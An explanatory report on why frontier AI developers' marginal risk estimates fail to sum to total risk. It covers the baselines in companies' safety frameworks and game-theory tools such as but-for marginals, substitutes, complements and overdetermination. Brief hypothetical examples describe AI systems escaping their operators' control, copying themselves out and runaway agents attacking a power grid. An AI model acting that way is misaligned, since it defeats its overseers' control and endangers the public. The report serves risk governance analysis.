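# Why marginal risk estimates from several frontier AI developers do not add up, and how shared risk can be divided

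## Marginal risk and the use of rival models as a baseline

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of these four has published a safety framework that lists the catastrophic harms the company is watching for, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help or a model escaping its operators' control, and the safeguards it intends to apply. How strong the safeguards should be depends on how large the risk is. A company can estimate how likely the harm is overall, or how much more likely its own model makes the harm when other companies already offer similar models. The second estimate, the marginal risk, is smaller, sometimes much smaller, and several developers allow for it in their frameworks. But catastrophic risk from AI comes from more than one developer at once, and it is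 not obvious that anyone could work out the total from their separate marginal estimates.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the but-for question

Suppose Ann and Ben share a fenced garden with two gates onto a busy road, and each leaves one gate open while a dog is in the garden. The dog has a 30 per cent chance of getting out onto the road. If either gate alone were open, the chance would be 28 per cent, because a dog that wants to leave will usually find the open gate. If both gates were shut, the chance would be zero.

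*Absolute risk* is the total probability or expected size of a harm, which here is 30 per cent. *Marginal risk* is the difference in risk between a situation and a *baseline*, the situation chosen for comparison. Ann's open gate adds 2 percentage points if the baseline is an afternoon when only Ben's gate is open, and 28 if the baseline is an afternoon when both gates are shut. Both figures are correct, so nobody can check a claim about marginal risk unless its baseline is stated.

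Ann gets the 2 points by holding everything fixed except her own gate. Lawyers do the same when they ask the *but-for* question about a harm that has already happened, such as whether the dog would have reached the road but for Ann's carelessness. For a risk, the answer is a number. An AI developer's *but-for marginal* is the total risk (the catastrophic risk that all the developers create together) minus the risk that would remain if that developer were absent and all the others carried on.

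*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London nonprofit GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), calls measuring marginal risk a sensible approach in general. The absolute risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate because such events are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and have little data behind them. But an evaluator can often compare two situations without knowing the probability of disaster in either. The baseline for a model might be a human doing the same task, the technology of some earlier year, or the company's own previous model. European transport regulation has a related principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

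Competitors are a stranger choice of baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to let it relax safety measures because a rival has caused more deaths. The closest precedent they offer is virus research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already hold may add relatively little risk. But they point out that those laboratories, unlike frontier AI companies, work under stringent regulators.

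### Baselines before and after modern AI

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, whoever made them. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

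The choice of baseline can determine whether a model is judged safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen with 2023 tools has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that five companies in turn release models that raise the chance to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent. If each company uses the best model already available as its baseline, each reports an increase of one percentage point. With 2023 tools as the baseline, the fifth company would have to report an increase of five. Alaga and Chen worry about this kind of sequence, in which every model looks incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

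In this example the reports do add up, since five increases of one point make five points. But each company judges only its own increase, and nobody is responsible for judging the total. The problem gets worse when all five models are available at once and each company asks how present risk would differ but for its own model. The maker of the third model can then truthfully say that withdrawing it would change nothing while the fifth remains available.

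Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their estimates, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. The first would take almost no effort. The last is much harder because no single developer controls aggregate risk.

### Rival models in the companies' frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, refer explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors. The six differ considerably in their wording and in how much depends on the comparison. This section presents the clauses of the five companies other than Anthropic as they stood at that date.

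OpenAI's marginal risk provision is the most explicit. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no such provision, and OpenAI added a section headed "marginal risk" in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's terms for its two danger levels, without comparable safeguards, the section allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to back that up. The baseline is therefore a world that already includes the other developer's less protected system.

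Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 the company wrote that it might or might not follow its own protocols, depending on whether other organisations in the field "adopt similar protocols". In September 2025 it removed that line but kept a narrower provision, which lets it adjust the recommended level of security if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security. The company's reason is that higher security then brings limited marginal benefit. It also kept a general remark that its security recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

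Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes the but-for question in its definition of danger. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this has the odd result that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because the scenario could still occur with the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and Meta may not apply it so literally.

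The evidence for the last two companies is thinner. Microsoft considers "the marginal capability uplift" of a model over currently available tools, including open-weights models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", and gives internet search as an example of such a tool. Other companies' models may well count as existing tools, but Amazon does not say so, and a stricter reader could count five companies instead of six. The survey by Williams and colleagues is good evidence of what developers have reserved the right to do, but it does not report any case of a company actually weakening a safeguard under one of these clauses.

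Developers may not know enough to use the right honestly. A company would first need to determine that a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, and Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger set of protections while still unsure whether the model required them. A company would also need to determine that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but rivals keep some safeguards confidential, and an outsider cannot infer all of them from a model's behaviour.

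A later episode makes this second step look even harder. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic ran all the traffic from its human feedback vendors, firms whose workers rate model outputs, without the filters that block dangerous biology. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog rud.is, reports that this covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic's retrospective review found no evidence of concerning misuse. But if a company can be wrong about its own safeguards for eleven months, its opinion of a competitor's safeguards should be treated as very uncertain.

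### Anthropic's procedure for marginal risk arguments

Anthropic's clause is the oldest of the six. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being on course to cause imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version set a much milder condition. If another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

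Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.4 (2026) followed on 8 July. The company now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It cites a collective action problem as its reason for not promising to follow those recommendations alone. It describes the old policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That slightly overstates the contrast, given the exception it had written in October 2024, though the exception is now more central to the policy.

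In a footnote, Anthropic defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower when one keeps in mind "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A company could make this kind of argument without producing a number. Which risks count as unavoidable also depends on the developer. The risk from OpenAI's models is unavoidable from Anthropic's position, and vice versa. If every developer adopted the definition, each one's risk would count as unavoidable in every report except its own, where it would look small because of the risks from the others.

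Anthropic does attach conditions to arguments of this kind. It promises to acknowledge when it views a model as posing significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution "may be relatively limited". It also owes four further disclosures when two things are true together: it has determined that the absolute level of risk from systems like its own, across the industry, is high, and it is justifying its decision to go ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. It must then set out

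- what it knows about how its current and future capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how those comparisons entered its risk assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

A reader of all four disclosures would know much more about Anthropic's reasoning than most companies reveal. They would also know that Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high, because if it judged that risk to be only moderate, it could use a marginal risk argument without having to make any of the disclosures. They would not necessarily have an estimate of total risk, or even of Anthropic's marginal contribution, because neither is on the list.

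A marginal risk argument can also change who must approve a Risk Report. Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, approve the report and then share it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with power over part of the Board's membership. If marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic does not define "major", or "partly", the word it uses to set the threshold for the disclosures. Anthropic must obtain an outside reviewer if the report covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and is also heavily redacted, or if the Trust asks for one. Relying on a marginal risk argument does not by itself trigger this requirement.

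OpenAI's clause requires the company not to meaningfully raise overall risk and to stay safer than the rival it is reacting to, whereas Anthropic's marginal risk provisions regulate how the company explains itself and who has to agree. Anthropic's policy does contain substantive commitments elsewhere, such as maintaining or improving its present protections against biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic also uses rivals as a baseline for tightening its own standards. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to match or exceed their overall standard and to delay development as needed until it does. If it is clearly in the lead, it commits to require such a case of itself.

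### The Risk Reports of 2026

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In the first, *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic says it will address two levels of risk for each threat. It uses "marginal" for the risk its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. This is the same as the but-for marginal. It uses "absolute" for the risk across the industry "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours".

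That second quantity is useful but easy to mistake for total risk. It describes a hypothetical industry made up of companies like Anthropic. The true total could be higher if real competitors guard their models less carefully, or lower if their models are less capable. Version 3.4 of the policy also uses "absolute risk" in a different sense, to mean the risk that remains from a given threat after Anthropic's own mitigations, which isn't the total risk from all real developers either.

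Anthropic's February ratings were given in words rather than numbers. It rated both sabotage by its own models and the production of known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research and development "very low", and the production of novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary has one rating for each threat and does not rate marginal and absolute risk separately.

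Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering its models and activities as of 15 July. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the company's decision to cover both absolute risk and marginal risk given that other developers exist. Anthropic now rates all four threats "low", with varying confidence. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reports that the company raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic did so as a precaution, although it thought its own arguments probably still supported the old rating.

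According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also raised its published rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", because it had not noticed at the time that filters were missing on vendor traffic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but, by Mowshowitz's account, had not used it.

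Ratings in words are hard to compare across companies and impossible to add. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. By his account, Anthropic does offer some numbers for novel biological weapons, with a range from one catastrophe in 50 decades at the high end to one in 20,000 decades at the low end. The ends of this range differ by a factor of 400, and it describes the event as a whole, not any one developer's part in it. A company's marginal contribution could be real but far too small to detect within a range that wide.

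With all ratings at "low", Anthropic apparently has no duty yet to make the four extra disclosures, and it wrote in the July policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others race ahead, had not arisen. The procedure therefore remains largely untried. Suppose that situation does arise, and every developer honestly follows Anthropic's example. Each publishes a careful report in which it truthfully states that it adds little to the risk the others already impose. Ann reports her 2 percentage points and Ben reports his. What would someone who read all the reports know about total risk?

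## Why separate but-for estimates do not sum to the total

Ann's 2 percentage points and Ben's 2 add up to 4, but the dog has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the road. If Ann and Ben instead each reported the risk from their own gate with the other one shut, their reports would add up to 56. The individual estimates are all correct, but the first sum is far too low and the second is far too high. To work out how wrong such a sum can be, one needs to know the risk from every combination of developers, including combinations that have never existed.

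### The risk from each combination of developers

Let N be the set of all developers, S any group of them, and v(S) the risk if only the developers in S operated. The total risk is v(N). The risk with no developers, v(∅), is zero by convention, so v leaves out catastrophes that would have happened without any frontier AI company, such as a natural pandemic. Game theorists use the same notation for what a group of players can achieve together, and also set v(∅) to zero, as in *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022).

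The but-for marginal of a developer i is v(N) − v(N without i). *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) calls this a "top" marginal contribution, since it is what a player adds to the largest group it could join. The *stand-alone risk* of i is v(i), the risk i would create if it were the only developer. For Ann, the but-for marginal is 2 and the stand-alone risk is 28.

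Now take three invented developers, A, B and C, with these risks in percentage points:

| Developers operating | Risk |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 13 |
| B and C | 13 |
| A, B and C | 13 |

A and B are interchangeable. Either one brings the risk to 10 points, and the other then adds nothing. C adds a mostly separate risk.

In an example with 100 equally likely futures, A's model would be enough to cause a catastrophe in ten, and B's model would be enough in the same ten. C's would be enough in four, one of which is among those ten. With all three operating, catastrophe happens in 13 futures. Without C it happens in ten, so C's but-for marginal is 3 percentage points. Without either A or B alone, it still happens in 13, because the other's model is enough in the same ten futures. The three companies therefore truthfully report 0, 0 and 3 points,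 which add up to 3 of the 13 points of total risk.

The other ten points come from futures in which more than one model would have been enough on its own to cause a catastrophe. Removing any one developer would not prevent those catastrophes, so no but-for estimate includes them. The stand-alone risks sum to 24, which is too high because adding them counts each future once for every model that would have been enough on its own.

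Suppose A and B merge and otherwise carry on as before. Without the merged firm, only C would remain and the risk would be 4. The merged firm's but-for marginal is therefore 13 − 4 = 9, the same as the joint but-for marginal of A and B before the merger. The reported marginals now sum to 12 instead of 3, although no model or safeguard has changed. Conversely, C could reduce its marginal from 3 to zero by founding a second laboratory with an identical model, which is odd for a measure of how much danger a company adds.

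With more copies, the gap can equal the whole harm. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it freely. The first release does all the damage, which comes to 10 million units of utility. Each person's but-for damage is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway.

Computer scientists have had a similar problem when checking software. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes a test called coverage, in which an engineer changes one element in a model of a system and sees whether a property that used to hold still does. Because each test changes only one element, it sometimes misses deeper dependencies. A broader definition of a cause lets the engineer change other elements first. Under that definition A counts as a cause, because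 removing A after B lowers the risk from 13 to 4.

### Independent risks

A and B overlap completely, which is a special case. Suppose instead that n developers each have a probability p of triggering a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent, so that learning how one developer fared would tell an observer nothing about the others. The chance that a given developer does not trigger a catastrophe is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. So

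total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With one developer absent the total would be 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). The difference between the two, the but-for marginal, simplifies to p(1 − p)^(n−1). This is the chance that the developer in question triggers a catastrophe and none of the others does. Since there are n developers,

sum of but-for marginals = np(1 − p)^(n−1),

which is the chance that exactly one developer triggers a catastrophe. The total is the chance that at least one does. For five developers the two compare as follows:

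| Risk from each developer | Total risk | Sum of but-for marginals | Share of total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 98% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 32.8% | 80% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 36.0% | 43% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 15.6% | 16% |

Small independent risks nearly add up, because two developers will rarely both trigger a catastrophe if each has only a 1 per cent chance of doing so. When p is small, the sum of the but-for estimates falls short of the total risk by a proportion of about (n − 1)p/2, or 2 per cent in the top row. Williams and colleagues have this sort of case in mind when they write that if one risky model carries a 1 per cent chance of a loss-of-control event, two could double it. If the two risks are independent, the exact figure is 1.99 per cent.

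The sum of the marginals for five developers, shown in the third column of the table, peaks at about 41 points, when each has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Beyond that, the sum falls even as every company becomes more dangerous. A single company's marginal can also fall when only its rivals become more dangerous. If all five companies have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, each has a but-for marginal of 0.96 points. If four of them rise to 50 per cent while the fifth stays at 1 per cent, the fifth company's marginal falls to 0.06 points.

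The 98 per cent figure depends on independence as well as on small numbers. If all five companies use a technique with the same hidden flaw, and the flaw has a 1 per cent chance of leading all their models to disaster, the total is 1 per cent and every marginal is zero. Independence can also fail because people react to warnings. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the formula above for a collection of AI subsystems and calls it naive for this reason. If developers catch one system competently trying to copy itself out of their control, they will probably watch all similar systems more closely. In an extreme case they would withdraw all of them, and the risk would then be roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before any attempt is caught. Adding a clumsy system that gets caught early might even lower the total.

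David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, once suggested as a rule of thumb that one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total, because there are three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. This is about right for the top row of the table, where the total is 5.1 times each marginal.

A reader replied to Krueger with a case in which the rule fails. Three developers are each 80 per cent likely, independently, to build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has a 10 per cent chance of having aligned its system well enough that it won't. The outcome depends on whichever developer gets there first, because a well-aligned system would prevent later misaligned ones. The chance that at least one developer gets there is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, so the total risk is nine-tenths of that, or 89.28 per cent. With two developers, the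 chance is 96 per cent and the risk is 86.4 per cent. Each developer's but-for marginal is therefore 2.88 points, one thirty-first of the total, and the three marginals together add up to less than a tenth of it. Krueger agreed that the rule had been too simple, and added that it is more accurate when the risk is smaller.

In the reader's example, only the winner of a race can cause the disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes this possibility as an alternative case in its mathematical model of competing AI developers. The total risk is then the average of the competitors' risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning. In the model's base case, each competitor can cause a disaster independently, so the chances of safety multiply, as in the formula above.

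But-for marginals depend heavily on which of these assumptions is used. Five identical developers at 30 per cent create a total risk of 83 per cent if their risks are independent. If only the winner's risk counts, the total is 30 per cent. It stays at 30 per cent if any one developer drops out, because one of the other four wins instead, so all five could report a marginal of zero. When the developers differ, some marginals can be negative. Suppose a careful developer at 10 per cent and a reckless one at 30 per cent are equally likely to win, so that the total is 20 per cent. The total would be 30 per cent without the careful developer and 10 per cent without the reckless one, so their marginals are −10 and +10 percentage points, which sum to zero.

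### Adding developers one at a time

It is easy to find differences in risk that do add up. Start with no developers and bring in A, then B, then C. A raises the risk from zero to 10 points, B leaves it at 10, and C raises it to 13, so they add 10, 0 and 3. In symbols the sum is

v(A) + [v(AB) − v(A)] + [v(ABC) − v(AB)].

v(A) and v(AB) are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave v(ABC). The same cancellation happens with any number of developers in any order. In the order C, A, B, the developers add 4, 9 and 0, which again total 13. In the race between three developers, the first adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, for a total of 89.28.

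A developer's but-for marginal is the risk it adds when it comes last. Only one developer can come last in any given order, but when every company reports its but-for marginal, each one assumes that it does. A's and B's estimates of zero are each correct only for an order in which the other developer is already there, so no order makes both correct. This creates the gap between the sum of the estimates and the total risk, even if every company is honest and estimates the risks correctly.

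Epidemiologists use orders of this kind for diseases with several causes. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* defines a sequential fraction as the extra share of disease that would disappear if one more risk factor were removed from a population already free of certain others. Each sequential fraction is the difference between two joint fractions, so when sequential fractions are added in order, the joint fractions cancel in the same way as the terms above. Sequential fractions may be useful to a health authority that plans to introduce its measures one after another.

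When risks are reported as percentages of a total, the separate figures may not sum to the combined one, even if the underlying risks do. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* considers two exposures that never affect the same worker. One doubles the risk of cancer for 20 per cent of people and the other triples it for 30 per cent. The separate attributable fractions are 0.167 and 0.375, which sum to 0.542, but the fraction for both together is about 0.445. If the background risk is 1 unit, the exposures add 0.2 and 0.6 units separately and 0.8 together. The fractions don't sum because each divides the added risk by a different total (0.2 by 1.2, 0.6 by 1.6 and 0.8 by 1.8). AI developers who want their estimates to be added together should report percentage points of risk, not percentages of their own separate totals.

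In insurance, the word "marginal" has a second meaning, under which contributions can add up to the total. A firm with several lines of business needs less capital against losses than the lines would need separately, and Robert Merton and André Perold warned in 1993 of the dangers of dividing that capital among them. *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies* (2017) quotes the warning but argues that marginal contributions do add up. The two positions are compatible because Merton and Perold were concerned with adding or dropping an entire line, while the 2017 paper is concerned with selling slightly more of it. Contributions measured by such small changes add up if the capital requirement scales with the business, so that 10 per cent more of every line requires 10 per cent more capital. The probability of a catastrophe does not scale like this because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, and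 a developer's absence is a large change anyway.

Adding developers one at a time in a fixed order makes their contributions sum to the total, but it doesn't settle how much of the total each developer deserves. A adds 10 points if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, although their models are equally dangerous. Ordering them by release date would assign all 10 points to whichever company released first. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, avoids choosing an order by averaging a developer's addition over every possible order.

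### Substitutes and complements

Developers are *substitutes* if adding one to a group never raises the risk by more than adding it to a smaller group within that group would. A, B and C meet this definition. A, for example, adds 10 points alone, 9 when only C is present, and none when B is present, with or without C. For substitutes, the but-for marginals sum to at most the total, and the stand-alone risks sum to at least the total. Both results follow from the definition and the one-at-a-time sum.

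1. Bring in the developers in any order. Their additions sum to v(N).
2. Each developer joins a group no larger than the group of all the others. Since they are substitutes, it adds at least as much there as it would in last place, which is its but-for marginal. So the but-for marginals sum to at most v(N).
3. Each developer also joins a group at least as large as the empty one. It adds at most what it would add to nobody, which is its stand-alone risk. So the stand-alone risks sum to at least v(N).

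For A, B and C, this gives 3 ≤ 13 ≤ 24, and for the garden, 4 ≤ 30 ≤ 56. With substitutes, each sum equals the total only if no developer affects how much risk another adds.

The proof shows that if the developers are substitutes, someone who read every company's report could add up the marginal risks to get a lower bound on the total, but that bound may be useless. For example, three identical developers whose models are dangerous in exactly the same futures would each report zero, whether the total was 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

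Developers are *complements* when each adds more risk if the others are present. Both inequalities then reverse. Suppose a terrorist needs models from two different companies to carry out an attack, and the risk is 10 per cent when both are available. Removing either company would bring the risk to zero, so each has a but-for marginal of 10 percentage points. The marginals sum to 20 points, twice the total, while the stand-alone risks sum to zero. If the attack needed models from five companies and the total risk were still 10 per cent, the marginals would sum to 50 points.

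The same double counting occurs with good outcomes and with diseases. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and is worth 15 units of benefit, so each can claim all 15. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that the attributable fractions for one disease can sum to more than 100 per cent. A case of heart disease that results from smoking, inactivity and a poor diet together counts towards all three fractions.

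Competition between developers could make them complements even if nobody uses their models together. Suppose either of two companies would create a 3 per cent risk by itself, because it could take its time, but together they create a 12 per cent risk because they race each other. Each has a but-for marginal of 9 points, which includes the harm it does by hurrying its rival, so the marginals sum to 18 points when the total risk is only 12 per cent.

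The mathematical literature has other terms for what this report calls substitutes and complements. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) uses the standard ones, "submodular" for substitutes and "supermodular" for complements. "Convex" usually means complements, as in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026), but in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010) it means substitutes.

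Developers may be substitutes for one danger and complements for another, or a mixture of both within a single danger. Suppose an attack needs C's model and either A's or B's, and the risk is 10 per cent when these are available. A and B each have a marginal of zero and C has a marginal of 10 percentage points, so the sum happens to equal the total. A reader who doesn't know how the developers' risks combine cannot tell from the marginal estimates whether their sum is too low, too high or right by accident.

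### Small increases that never cross a threshold

Risk can also go unnoticed when the reports do add up to the total, as with the five companies that each raised a terrorist's chance of success by one point. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) uses the term "collective catastrophic risk" for cases where each AI model in a family is below the threshold for catastrophic risk but the models together may exceed it.

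This problem has a different remedy from the gap between but-for marginals and the total. Suppose a regulator regards 5 points as the most risk that society should accept. If ten models in turn each add 0.9 points, no single report reaches the limit, but a regulator who adds them up will find 9 points and can act. By contrast, A, B and C report 0, 0 and 3, which add up to 3 points, under the limit, although the total is 13. The regulator cannot calculate that total from the reports and has to estimate the risk from all three companies together.

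Krueger points out that a company can also reduce the marginal risk of every step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. The problem is worse when there are many companies. If ten of them each increase the risk by 1 per cent in a month, the month's increase is 10 per cent.

A fixed baseline, such as the pre-AI one, would help with this gradual build-up. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says static standards offer consistency and clear benchmarks but could handicap development, depending on what other actors do. But a fixed baseline does not remove the overlap between developers. If A, B and C all used the pre-AI baseline, they would report something close to their stand-alone risks of 10, 10 and 4. A and B would each exceed the 5-point limit, which is probably what the regulator wants, but the reports would now add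 up to 24.

Few AI developers seem prepared to judge total risk of any kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks tend to cover whether each individual risk is acceptable, but often leave out or only imply how to judge several risks together. This finding is about the different risks of one company's system, which should be easier to combine than the risks of rival companies. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

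### What it means for a developer to be absent

The total, v(N), is the risk in the actual world. A but-for marginal also requires v(N without i), the risk in a hypothetical world without developer i, and that risk depends on how the developer comes to be absent. The examples so far have removed a developer and left everything else unchanged.

Suppose nobody had ever founded C. Its founders and investors might have built much the same company under another name. The risk would then still be 13, and C's marginal risk would be zero. Sempere makes this point about the Iodine Global Network, which promotes iodised salt. Its but-for impact is zero if another organisation would have taken its place. But without C, A and B might have lacked research that they copied, or the competition that made them hurry. The risk would then be below 10, and C's marginal risk would be above 3.

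If C stops today, A and B keep everything they have learned from it. If C has released its models' parameters, anyone who downloaded them keeps them too. Stopping would remove the danger from models that C still controls and from those it has yet to build. This reduction may be much smaller than the risk C has contributed since its founding, and it is the relevant quantity only for deciding what C should do next.

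Without C, its staff and customers could also go elsewhere. If its researchers moved to A and rebuilt the same model there, the risk would return to 13, and all three reported estimates would then be 0. If its customers moved to a company with weaker safeguards, the risk could be higher without C than with it. It is unlikely that everyone would move, however. Williams and colleagues question whether would-be attackers always know that a competitor's riskier model exists, and whether they could always switch to it easily.

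Even partial replacement can leave a large gap between the sum of but-for estimates and the total. Sempere supposes that the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. If it had spent nothing, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, money it could use for nothing else. The foundation's but-for impact is $500,000 and the department's is zero, so the sum is half of the $1 million of nets that people received.

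If replacement were complete, every but-for marginal would be zero. Any surviving company would absorb the staff, customers and methods of those that closed, so v(S) would be 13 for every group containing at least one developer. Each company could correctly report that closing by itself would not reduce the risk. But if they all closed together, the risk would fall from 13 to zero, because no company would be left to absorb anything.

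The remaining companies might also change how carefully they work. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each competitor chooses how much to spend on safety and on performance given what the others will do. Estimating the effect of removing one competitor while holding the others' spending fixed would generally give the wrong answer, because the others would adjust their spending. The model does not allow companies to enter or fully leave the competition, but Jensen and colleagues suggest adding this as a worthwhile extension.

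Climate scientists have also had to choose what to remove. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* (2025) describes a study of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Saudi Aramco and Gazprom that compares actual damage from extreme heat with a "but for" scenario without the five companies' emissions. Removing the companies themselves would be different, because other producers would presumably have sold some of the same oil and gas. A calculation that allowed for this would attribute less damage to the five, but would be much harder to do because it would require estimating how the oil industry would have developed without them.

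An AI developer could likewise estimate the effect of a narrower change than its own disappearance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses that let them adjust their protections when a rival's are weaker. For that decision, the relevant comparison is between the same company with and without the safeguard. This comparison requires less guesswork because the company's customers and researchers would mostly stay where they are. It can also give quite a different answer. A company whose disappearance would change little, because its rivals would take over its work, might still reduce the risk considerably by protecting its own models better.

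## Overdetermination and the AI risks that show it

The gap between the total risk and the sum of but-for marginals depends on how the developers' dangers combine. Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when it has more causes than it needs, so that removing one would not prevent it. Several different arrangements of causes fit that description, and AI risks don't all follow the same one.

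### Five ways causes can combine

In Dyrkolbotn's (2017) *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. If the doses act together, they are *simultaneous sufficient causes* of his death, and neither was necessary because the other alone would have killed him. An AI equivalent would be runaway agents from two companies attacking a power grid on the same night, when either attack alone would have blacked it out.

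In *preemption*, one cause produces the outcome and prevents a backup from doing so. Suppose Jane poisons Bob's tea while Julie watches, ready to do it herself if Jane loses her nerve. Jane kills Bob, but he would have died anyway. Similarly, a terrorist might build a weapon with one company's model when a rival's model would have helped just as much.

Sometimes causes meet a *threshold with some to spare*. Suppose three people each give Bob half a lethal dose of poison. No one's half is enough to kill him, but he would still have died if any one of them had given him nothing. Similarly, suppose an attacker needs 1,000 AI agents running at once, and each of three companies blocks any customer who runs more than 500. The attacker needs accounts at only two of the companies, so the attack could go ahead without any one of the three.

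With a *common cause*, the separate contributions all stem from one fault. Jane and Julie both mean well, and each gives Bob medicine from the same chemist, who has filled the whole batch with poison. The earlier example of a hidden flaw in a technique that every developer uses has this structure. Let q be the probability that the flaw exists and is bad enough for any one model to cause a catastrophe. The models of any non-empty group S of developers cause a catastrophe exactly when the flaw is this bad, so v(S) = q. With at least two developers, the group that remains when developer i leaves is also non-empty, so the but-for marginal of i is q − q = 0.

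If Jane and Julie give half a dose each and nobody else gives any, they are *complements*, and the but-for question correctly identifies both as causes. Two AI systems might be complements if one could break out of its company's servers and the other had the skills to keep both running outside.

If the total risk is 10 percentage points in every case, the five arrangements give these figures:

| Structure | Developers | Each but-for marginal | Sum of but-for marginals | Sum of stand-alone risks |
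|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous sufficient causes | Either of two is enough | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Preemption | One of two acts, the other would have | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Threshold with one to spare | Any two of three are enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common cause | Two share one flaw | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Complements | Both of two are needed | 10 | 20 | 0 |

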